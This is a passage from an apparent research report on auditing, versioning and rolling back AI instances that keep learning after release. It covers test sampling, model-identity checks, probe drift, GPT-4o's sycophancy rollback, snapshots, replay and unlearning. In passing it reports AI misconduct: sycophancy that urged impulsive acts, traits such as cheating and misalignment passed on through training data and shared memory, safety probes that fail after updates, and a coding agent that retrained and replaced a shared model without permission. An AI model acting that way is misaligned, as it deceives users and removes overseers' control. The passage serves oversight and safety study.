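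If she only wants the average failure rate, she can manage with far fewer tests, provided she spreads them widely. Two tests of the same instance tend to agree, so the second adds less information than a test of a different instance would. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview several people from one household. If the auditor gives *n* tests to each of *m* instances, the results tell her as much about the average as

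mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests. Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between instances. It is 0 if all instances fail at the same rate, and 1 if each instance either always passes or always fails. With ρ = 0.05, the value of 100,000 tests depends heavily on how she divides them:

| Instances | Tests on each | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | about 1,960 |
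| 1,000 | 100 | about 16,800 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 69,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

Further tests on the same 100 instances would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed *m*/ρ, or 2,000.

Even a ρ of 0.05 is large enough to matter. In the earlier example, where 99% of instances never show a fault and 1% show it in 3.5% of their replies, ρ is only about 0.035. Yet an auditor who picks 100 instances at random has a 37% chance of picking no faulty ones. She could then run 100,000 tests on them without seeing a failure. If she treated the tests as independent, she would put the average failure rate below 3 in 100,000, when it is really 35 in 100,000.

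She would do better to start with one test on each of 100,000 instances. She should see about 35 failures, enough to estimate the average failure rate reasonably well. She can then test each instance that failed another 100 times. If all instances share the fault equally, these 3,500 tests should produce one or two more failures. If the fault is concentrated in 1% of instances, they should produce about 120. So with only 3,500 more tests she can tell whether the fault is shared or concentrated, although if it is concentrated, she has still found only about 35 of the 10,000 faulty instances.

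### When identical copies fail together

Identical copies also share every flaw, so an attacker's prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards should work on the others too.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of responding disastrously to some rare event, such as a corrupted feed of market prices. With a million identical instances, there is a 1% chance that all of them fail at once; otherwise none does. If each instance had its own independent 1% chance, about 10,000 would almost certainly fail. The expected number of failures is 10,000 in both cases. Differing instances are safer if society could cope with 10,000 failures but not with a million, while identical ones are much safer if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

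Researchers call the use of one system by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone makes the same mistakes. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a good applicant whom the model wrongly rejects is turned down by all of them.

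Separate updating would make instances less alike, but it probably wouldn't make their failures independent. The instances all inherit the reference checkpoint's flaws, and pressures common to all users push them in the same direction. Even models from different companies often err together. On 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggested overlapping training data as one cause. Some of the correlation may instead arise because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that estimates of monoculture depend on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the analyst compares. Under some of these choices, the measured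 monoculture almost disappears.

A drawback of identical copies is that they can all fail at once. Letting instances drift is a haphazard way to reduce this risk, because nobody chooses which flaws they will stop sharing. An operator worried about it could instead run two or three different frozen models and test each one. Findings about one copy of a model would still apply to its other copies.

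### Checking which model customers are using

An audit is useful to customers only if they are using the model that the auditor examined. Outsiders can rarely confirm this, even for models with fixed weights. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviews the public documentation of seven developers and six companies that host models. It checks for a full "chain of custody" linking published safety results to the model that answers users' requests. A full chain requires a versioned record of what the developer tested, a visible identifier for the version in use, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests. None of the 13 providers met all three requirements. Four small trials in the paper also found that behaviour could vary with the language of the request, between services offering DeepSeek V3, and over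 time, but outsiders could not determine why without a chain of custody.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that seven of nine developers publish numerical safety results, so the missing link isn't due to a lack of testing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not link the two names. DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for ten successive releases over 19 months. Anthropic came closest, by stating that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, and an outsider cannot verify that the service runs the released one.

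Outsiders who want to run their own tests may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. They scored the developers from public documents, so a company may keep better records privately. Better public identification is possible, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code computed from its contents.

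Some developers supply technical identifiers, but these may not show whether a model has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a label that OpenAI attached to each response to identify the server configuration behind it. Over two months they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 labels. Even the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different labels, and no single label accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses. The label also depends on software and hardware, so these changes do not show that the weights changed, but an auditor could not use the label to prove that the weights had stayed the same either.

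Auditors can also compare outputs, which doesn't require the provider's help. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the service under examination. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they contain the same token, then calculates

similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

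Suppose two trusted answers match at 20 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 20, and a trusted answer and a service answer match at only 15. The result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. If both groups came from the same model, it would be close to 0. The auditor shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large it could be by chance alone.

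With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected quantization or hidden watermarks 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and the answers from 11 did not match the released weights. Newer tests better allow for harmless differences in how companies run a model. The test from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) correctly passed all 26 ordinary honest services it examined. It also detected 10% substitution of another model with a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents.

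*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting much smaller changes. A program sends the letter "x" and requests the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the program averages them over several requests and compares the averages over time. In laboratory trials this could reveal a single step of fine-tuning, and an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, nearly all in open-weight models. The method can't distinguish new weights from new server software, and only 23% of the services they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter supplied the probabilities it needs.

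A test like this would work well with shared updating, because it could reveal an update that the developer hadn't announced. With separate updating, it would correctly detect that every instance keeps changing, but the auditor would also need to know whether a change came from the instance's approved learning or from something else, such as tampering. To check an instance's identity, she would have to compare it with its own latest snapshot. The rank-based test that *DiFR* (2025) describes compares a service's outputs with the probabilities from a trusted local copy, so auditing a million instances this way would require a million trusted copies.

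Many of those instances would probably consist of a shared model and a private adapter. Chauvin and colleagues found adapter training especially hard to detect. In a small Qwen model, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The auditor also has to check that the adapter matches the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked six public adapters listed for Llama 3.1 and rejected two. One of the two had been made for Llama 3 and caused large, noise-like changes when attached to Llama 3.1. Two of four adapters for a Mistral model also failed the checks.

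Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a more secure solution, in which protected hardware signs each response together with a record of the weights and settings that produced it. This needs the provider's cooperation and would be expensive at commercial scale. An auditor could use the signed record to establish exactly which version of an instance gave an answer, but would then have to find out whether anyone had tested that version.

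### Reproducing an incident

Investigators also need to know which version was running when something goes wrong. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis note that regulators acted in several jurisdictions, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which had replaced it.

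To reproduce a learning instance's failure, an investigator needs the weights it had at the time. The current weights may behave differently, perhaps because the instance has since learned from the user's complaint. An incident may be discovered weeks later, so the operator has to save snapshots of the weights before anyone knows which ones will be needed.

Finding the cause is harder too. In the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez points out that the harm could come from the original training, from learning after release, or from both together. Snapshots let an investigator test which explanation is right. She first gives the reference checkpoint the context of the incident. If the checkpoint fails as often as the instance did, the fault was there at release, and every other instance may have it.

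If the reference checkpoint doesn't fail, she can try the snapshot halfway between release and the incident, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. With 1,000 snapshots, this takes about ten steps. If the faulty version fails only 1% of the time, she needs about 300 attempts at each step to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, or about 3,000 in all, which is practical for a computer. The search relies on the fault having appeared at one point and stayed. If it grew gradually, she would have to measure the failure rate at many snapshots instead.

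Once she has found the responsible update, she can apply it to copies of other instances. If they all develop the fault, the new data probably caused it. If only some do, their earlier learning must have mattered too. An employer investigating an employee's terrible decision can't run a test like this. The ability to copy instances therefore keeps much of its value for investigations even after the instances are no longer identical, provided someone saves the snapshots.

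### Do findings about a model's internals survive updates?

Auditors who have the weights can also examine a model's internal activity. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that detects something specific in that activity, such as a harmful request. Researchers often rate probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe trained on one frozen copy works equally well on all the others.

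A probe trained on one version of a model may not work after an update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models and kept them fixed while changing the models. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, compared with about 2% for quantization. Probes for private information failed most often, and probes for requests that a model should refuse were the most reliable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance, so the information was still there, but in a form that the old probes detected less reliably.

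Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports better results after heavier training. The probes detect unsafe requests by measuring a model's internal activity along a particular direction. When developers turned four base models into chat or reasoning models, this direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUC on the main test changed by −0.011 to +0.027. One reason is that the rotation was partly towards directions along which the prompts hardly differed, so the old boundary still separated most safe prompts from unsafe ones. The two studies may disagree partly because Tsatsos chose the best layer of each model for one kind of probe, whereas Duan averaged over several layers and four kinds.

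A probe can keep a good AUC after a model update and still raise many more false alarms. An operator has to choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm, and an update can move the scores of harmless requests across that threshold without changing their order much. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then tested them on updated versions of public models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case.

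These faults are fairly easy to repair. In Duan's method, an engineer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculates a mapping from the new internal activity to the old, and applies the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC. Shire and Kim found that such mappings often left the false-alarm rate wrong, but resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts corrected it in all nine cases in their first set. A program could make both repairs for every instance after every update, but someone would still need labelled harmful examples to check that the probe was catching what it should.

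More detailed accounts of a model's internals transfer less consistently between versions. Tsatsos reports that Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to the chat versions. This worked almost as well as training a new autoencoder for Mistral-7B, but worked poorly for a small Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that features from a base model remained relevant in its chat version but became active in different patterns. An auditor could therefore recognise a feature after an update and still be wrong about when it matters, a problem that Olah's footholds do not have when the weights are frozen.

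Auditors can also study the update itself by comparing the model before and after it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple method. The researchers ran both versions on ordinary web text unrelated to the training and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the updated model's activity, the model produced text much like its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote baking instructions when they asked for a joke about a barista. An AI auditing agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

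However, mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. An assistant that learns from a working day's conversations is always learning from such a mixture, so its updates would probably be harder to interpret. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also notes that existing versions of another comparison tool, the crosscoder, are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes caused by fine-tuning.

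A tool that works across many instances would be more useful than one that needs an expert for each. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of variants of one Llama model, each with a known quirk, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter to make each variant describe its quirk when asked. They tested it on 56 new variants that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour and deny it. An auditing agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, with ten guesses per model, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

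The adapter was worse at reporting behaviours that the shared starting model already had, so it is better suited to finding what an instance has learned since release. It also produces false reports. In one trial, about 16% of its answers claimed that a model was deliberately underperforming when the model had not been trained to do so. *W2T* (2026) studies an even quicker method, inferring what an adapter does directly from its weights, but warns against treating the results of such tools as definitive judgements about safety.

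An unreliable screening tool can still save auditors a lot of work. Suppose 10,000 of a million instances are faulty, and the tool flags 60% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 6,000 faulty instances and 49,500 sound ones. About 11% of the flagged instances are faulty, compared with 1% of all instances, so experts who examine only flagged instances will find faults about 11 times as often as they would by picking instances at random. The tool will miss the other 4,000 faulty instances, which will stay in use until a customer complains or another check finds them.

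## Undoing a bad update

If every instance runs the same frozen weights, engineers can replace a faulty checkpoint everywhere with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given before every conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that free users got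 the old version back before paying users did.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the model did well on benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

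Nearly every step of the recovery from the sycophantic GPT-4o update relied on everyone having the same weights. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A complaint from any GPT-4o user was evidence about the model all the others were using, so nobody had to work out which copies had the fault. One new system prompt reached every copy, and one earlier checkpoint, which the public had already used, could replace them all.

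Even then, the right version to restore was not entirely obvious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of" updates, and CTV News mentions a user who noticed a change of tone in late March. If the problem had been building since then, the restored version may have had a milder form of it. One user's impression is weak evidence, though, and OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. The rollback also removed the good parts of the update, which was meant to add fresher data and make better use of memory.

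### Repairing instances that differ

Suppose instead that a million instances learn separately and some become sycophantic. Engineers first have to detect the fault, but only a hospital's own staff see how its instance behaves, and some may enjoy the praise, as the people who tried the GPT-4o update did. The operator could pool complaints from all its customers, but a fault in 1% of instances would hardly change the average complaint rate.

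The engineers then have to find the other affected instances. Screening tools and records can help. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learns after release. If the hospital's instance picked up a dangerous shortcut from a faulty equipment manual, engineers could search the logs for every other instance that learned from the same manual. This search would miss instances that acquired the fault in another way.

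An investigator can find the responsible update with a halving search, which needs about ten tests for 1,000 snapshots. The search always ends at a faulty snapshot that follows a sound one, but the fault may have first appeared earlier. Suppose a hospital's instance of a model starts giving careless advice about doses at update 200, stops at update 400 and starts again at update 700. The first test, on snapshot 500, finds nothing wrong, so the investigator searches only later snapshots and ends at update 700. She misses the earlier episode and any patients it harmed.

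If the fault builds up gradually, no single update is responsible. Suppose the share of careless answers rises evenly from 0 to 1% over 1,000 updates, or 0.001 percentage points per update. Halfway through, an investigator would need about 780 million answers from each of two neighbouring snapshots to have an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. She can find out roughly when the rate passed 0.5%, but the update that took it past 0.5% contributed no more than any other. Updates may also do harm only in combination, as OpenAI's changes seem to have done, and then she would trace the fault to whichever came last.

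Next, the engineers have to choose a restore point. The latest snapshot that passes their tests preserves the most learning but may already contain a weaker form of the fault. The reference checkpoint is the version they know best, but restoring it loses everything the instance has learned. Whichever they choose, the restored instance will go back to the same users, who will probably reward the same answers as before. Unless the engineers also change what it learns from, it may well develop the fault again.

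They also want to keep the useful learning. They can calculate exactly how the bad update changed the weights, but subtracting that change doesn't undo its effect on later updates. In the one-weight memory described earlier, the first lesson raised the weight from 0 to 2.4, and the second lowered it to 1.92. Subtracting the first lesson's 2.4 leaves −0.48, because the second lesson's correction to the first remains. A memory that had received only the second lesson would have stayed at 0.

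Developers can make a bad update easier to undo by keeping changes separate from the start. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026), each correction to a model has its own key in a routing table. In a small demonstration, deleting a key restored the model's original answer to the corrected question, while the other corrections kept working. These corrections were individual facts, which are much easier to separate than a habit of flattery strengthened by thousands of conversations. *Beyond Learning* (2026) studies how to restore a skill lost in an update by transplanting parts of a model. This method assumes that the skill depends mainly on a few inner layers.

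### The cost of keeping snapshots

These repairs mostly depend on someone having saved the right checkpoints. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) points out that without a checkpoint, developers have to retrain the model from scratch.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Thirty daily snapshots of each of a million instances would need

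30 × 1,000,000 × 140 GB = 4.2 billion GB

or 4.2 exabytes. If storage costs one cent per gigabyte per month, that comes to $42 million a month.

Adapters are far smaller. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for the common type known as LoRA:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here *W₀* is one of the model's frozen matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and α sets the strength of the change. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank. Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together contain r(d + k) numbers. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. Adapters for all the matrices of a typical 70-billion-weight model contain about 200 million numbers, or 0.4 gigabytes. The same 30 million snapshots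 would take 12 petabytes and cost $120,000 a month, or 12 cents per instance.

An exact snapshot of an instance that is still learning has to include more than its weights. Adam, a widely used method for calculating updates, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, which affect the size of the next update. Saving them at the same precision as the weights would triple both totals.

Thirty days may also be too short for faults that take months to notice. An operator could instead keep ten snapshots at widening intervals, roughly 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 days old. These would cover almost a year and a half using a third of the storage. But if the fault appeared between the two oldest snapshots, the investigator could only date it to within about eight months.

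### Replaying updates

An operator could also save snapshots less often and log the updates in between. To recover a particular version, engineers would load the last snapshot before it and repeat the logged updates. They could also leave out the bad update and recalculate the later ones, which avoids the problem with subtraction.

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) tested replaying training from a log on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The log recorded which examples each small batch contained, the random seed, the step size and the batch's place in the sequence. Without the examples themselves, the log took up 0.02% to 0.2% as much space as one checkpoint. Replaying it for the largest model reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights exactly, along with Adam's running averages. A replay that left out a random 5% of the examples exactly matched a separate run that also left them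 out.

But replay can be slow, because it has to start before the first example that engineers want to remove. If *m* unwanted examples lie at random points in a long run, the share of the run they must repeat is on average about

m / (m + 1)

On average, removing one example means replaying half the run, and removing 20 means replaying 95% of it. Replaying the largest model's run without a random 5% of the data took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original 3,183. Replay saves much more time when the bad update is recent.

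The experiments also depended on one fixed type of GPU (the chips that run most AI models) and unchanged software. Rounding can differ between GPU types, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes, and in a replay these differences can grow as later updates build on them.

Engineers can remove these differences, but doing so makes training less efficient. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware, including a different type of chip, and get exactly the same numbers. Training it this way cost about five times as much as with standard optimised software. Getting the same result each time on the same type of machine adds less overhead. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of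 about 20% in matrix multiplication speed from fixing the order of the sums, and describes the software that trained DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. An operator that chose this second method would have to keep suitable chips available for as long as it might need the log.

An inexact replay could still produce a usable instance, but that instance would be a new version and would need its own tests. A replay that leaves out the bad update also has the same problem as simulating months of deployment, because the repaired instance would learn from reactions to answers it never gave.

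### What restoring the weights leaves behind

Restoring the weights doesn't reverse what an instance did while it was faulty. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that engineers test in advance. If the instance has changed records in other systems, engineers may need to make compensating transactions, such as refunding a mistaken charge. Some actions, such as emailing a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, have no remedy. The paper recommends identifying these actions before an update goes into use and controlling them more strictly.

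Stored memory needs its own rollback. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) points out that restoring an earlier version of either the weights or the memory leaves changes to the other in place. For example, the restored GPT-4o could still receive notes from conversations with the sycophantic version. OpenAI says that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

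*ChronoMem* (2026) uses version control to track and reverse changes to an agent's memory, as programmers do with code. It compares restoring an earlier version of the memory with leaving the memory unchanged and telling the model to ignore everything after a certain point. Relying on such an instruction looks risky, because telling Shao and colleagues' programming agent to treat its notes only as references recovered little more than a quarter of the refusals it had lost.

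The fault may also have spread to other instances. If they share a memory, one instance's notes can influence the rest. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that harmful goals could pass to later agents in this way, and that having another model screen the notes only halved the rate.

### Faults that spread through training

One instance can also affect another by producing text that the other learns from. The text may pass on a trait that it has no visible connection to, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a "teacher" model instructed to prefer owls wrote number sequences. A "student" model trained on these numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers also trained students on a misaligned teacher's solutions to school mathematics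 problems, after filtering out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. About 8% of the students' answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Models that only read a teacher's numbers in their context did not acquire its preference.

A simplified version of the paper's theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* gives the effect of each weight on each output. A student that takes a small step towards imitating the new outputs moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

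Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

so unless the result is exactly zero, the student moves partly in the same direction as the teacher, whatever the outputs were about. Instances that learn separately are well suited to this kind of transfer, because they all start from the same reference checkpoint.

Transfer between models may not require a shared starting point. The original experiments found it between different models only for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably share one. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found it in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

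More complicated traits can spread too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model that cheated at computer chess, in *Beyond Owls*. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible tokens, which an instance would not get from reading another's reports. But skill at counting letters spread through ordinary text. A student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

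Adapters may make the problem worse. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. Transfer could still occur when all the weights changed, but it took far more data. Nief and colleagues had reported that the smallest adapters transmitted little, but Feng and colleagues corrected this result by tuning the step size separately for each rank. In the earlier experiments, the effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, so spread between real instances might be patchy.

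After rolling back a faulty instance, engineers would also have to find every instance that had learned from its outputs, directly or through other instances. The lineage record would have to show where each instance's training text came from, because engineers might find nothing wrong by reading the text.

### Deleting personal data

Old snapshots may contain what the model learned from data that people have since asked an operator to delete. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. How this right applies to a model's weights depends on the case, but language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data.

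Suppose a patient asks on 20 June for her records to be erased, and the hospital removes them from its files and from the current weights. On 25 June the instance develops a fault, and engineers restore the snapshot from 15 June, which brings back what the model learned from her records. To prevent this, the hospital has to clean or delete its old snapshots, or, after a rollback, repeat any deletions made since the snapshot. Abdullah X warns that removing records from the data used for replay still leaves any copies in backups, caches and checkpoints. The log may also identify people if it lists whose examples the model learned from, so the paper suggests using protected pseudonyms. Deleting snapshots after 30 days would reduce the privacy problem but prevent engineers from going back further when they discover an older fault.

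Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Exact methods retrain the affected part without the data. One of them, SISA, divides the training data among separate models and combines their outputs, so deleting an example requires retraining only the model that learned from it. With 20 equal parts, removing one example means retraining at most a twentieth of the system.

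Approximate methods change the existing weights instead. One reverses the usual update rule:

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇L(θ_old; d)

Raising the loss on the unwanted data *d* makes the model less likely to reproduce it, but can also destabilise the model. Abdullah X cites evidence that private information can still leak after unlearning, and that behaviour a model appears to have forgotten can sometimes return quickly. The return of forgotten behaviour is especially serious for an instance that keeps learning, because an ordinary update might trigger it.

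Unlearning also requires engineers to know which data to remove. They can usually identify one patient's records, but a sycophantic instance may have learned its habit from thousands of conversations that each look harmless. Barez compares removing harmful patterns from weights to "brain surgery", which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, whereas an operator can delete a document from an outside store. Approximate unlearning therefore seems a poor replacement for rollback when a model's general behaviour has gone wrong. Engineers could still use it to remove known records from a snapshot before restoring it, provided they test the result.

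## Version schemes that keep a tested reference model

Rollback, replay and unlearning all require engineers to know which weights an instance had at a given time. Operators can record this with little overhead. They can also limit what learning can change, so that more of the original test results stay valid.

### Records that identify each version

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated code, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If a hospital's weights have the same hash as the reference checkpoint, the weights are identical, and every finding about the checkpoint's weights applies to the hospital's.

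A mismatch is much less informative, because changing one weight in its ninth decimal place alters the hash as completely as training that makes the model malicious. The two versions of the two-weight model described earlier gave the same answers, but their files would have different hashes. An auditor who finds a mismatch knows only that she has to investigate further. The hash also covers only the weights file, so stored memory, system prompts and serving software need their own hashes.

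A lineage record connects the hashes. The entry for each version should contain the hash of its weights, the hash of the version it came from, the data and settings for the update, the tests it passed and the name of whoever approved it. To make later tampering visible, the operator can also include the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, record *n*)

where *H* is the hash function. If somebody rewrites the entry for an update in March, the hashes of all later entries no longer fit, and anyone who kept a copy of a recent one can tell. At a kilobyte per entry, records for 30 million snapshots would take up only 30 gigabytes.

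Users need a version name they can quote. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez points out that a name such as GPT-4-0613 is useful because everyone knows which model it means. A model that changes with every conversation has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. One solution is a two-part name, such as "R12-H47" for a hospital's 47th update since reference checkpoint 12. The service could display the date of the last full test beside it. A doctor who complains about an answer could then give investigators the exact version. The name would not show whether those 47 updates had affected safety.

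Operators should also require permission for every weight change. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reported that a coding agent asked to fix a faulty application retrained and replaced the model it shared with that application, though nobody had told it to.

### Frozen weights with readable memory

The simplest way to keep a tested model is to leave its weights unchanged and have it store what it learns as text. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, by the forum writer HunterJay, describes an assistant that writes short notes and longer documentation at the end of each task. The notes go into the context of every later task, and the documentation goes into files that the assistant can look up. A note might record that a company prefers German, while the documentation might explain how the company's billing system works.

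Space for notes is limited, because the model has to read all of them each time. HunterJay imagines a context of 1 million tokens, of which a task needs 500,000. If the assistant does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, it will fill the remaining space in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

HunterJay considers this close to the worst case, since most notes could point to the documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. Before then, the developer would probably release a new model, which could inherit the notes and rewrite them more compactly. Weights trained for a single customer are harder to carry over, and HunterJay suspects the customer would have to retrain them for each new model.

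People may be able to read the notes without being able to predict their effects. The refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' programming agent fell by nearly half after it wrote itself notes on strategy. Testers therefore have to try the model with long, realistic memories. These are difficult to invent because real notes, such as those from six months in a hospital, refer to one another and to real events.

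Models also have to learn to take good notes and to ignore irrelevant ones. HunterJay found that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note in its context, whereas Claude ignored it. To address this, HunterJay proposes rewarding a model according to how well a fresh copy performs with its notes, with a penalty for length. Some of the fresh copy's tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that it learns when to ignore them. HunterJay acknowledges that this training could produce dense notes that are hard for people to read. The design would then lose much of its advantage over changing the weights.

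### A frozen model with separate adapters

An operator who wants some learning in the weights can confine it to an adapter. The developer freezes and hashes the reference checkpoint, and learning from each customer changes only the adapter's small matrices. Removing the adapter restores the exact model that passed the tests. Barez suggests a similar separation, in which stable components produce the model's safety behaviour and others learn.

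This works only if engineers keep the adapter separate. Hoy and Celik describe systems that merge each adapter into the model before training the next one. After a merge, engineers can reliably restore the earlier model only from a saved copy.

An adapter can change a model's behaviour even if the original weights stay intact, because the output depends on both. Suppose a frozen layer gives a dangerous request a score of 3, and the model refuses anything above 2. If an adapter adds −1.5, the score falls to 1.5 and the model complies, although the frozen weights still match their hash. Something similar happened in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where safety fell sharply although only an adapter's weights changed.

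Testers therefore have to examine the adapter and the model together. If customers can combine adapters, the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A hospital with three adapters, for medicine, its house style and its own records, could run seven combinations, and a hospital with ten adapters could run 1,023.

Adapters also tie customers to one reference checkpoint, since an adapter trained for one version may malfunction on the next. A reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 post by Byrnes, pointed to a possible remedy in Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA method, which uses a second network to generate an adapter directly from past material, without a separate training run. An operator could keep the hospital's documents and generate a new adapter for each new model. But the developer would first have to train a generating network for that model, and testers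 would still have to examine the new adapter.

### Updates that must pass a quick test

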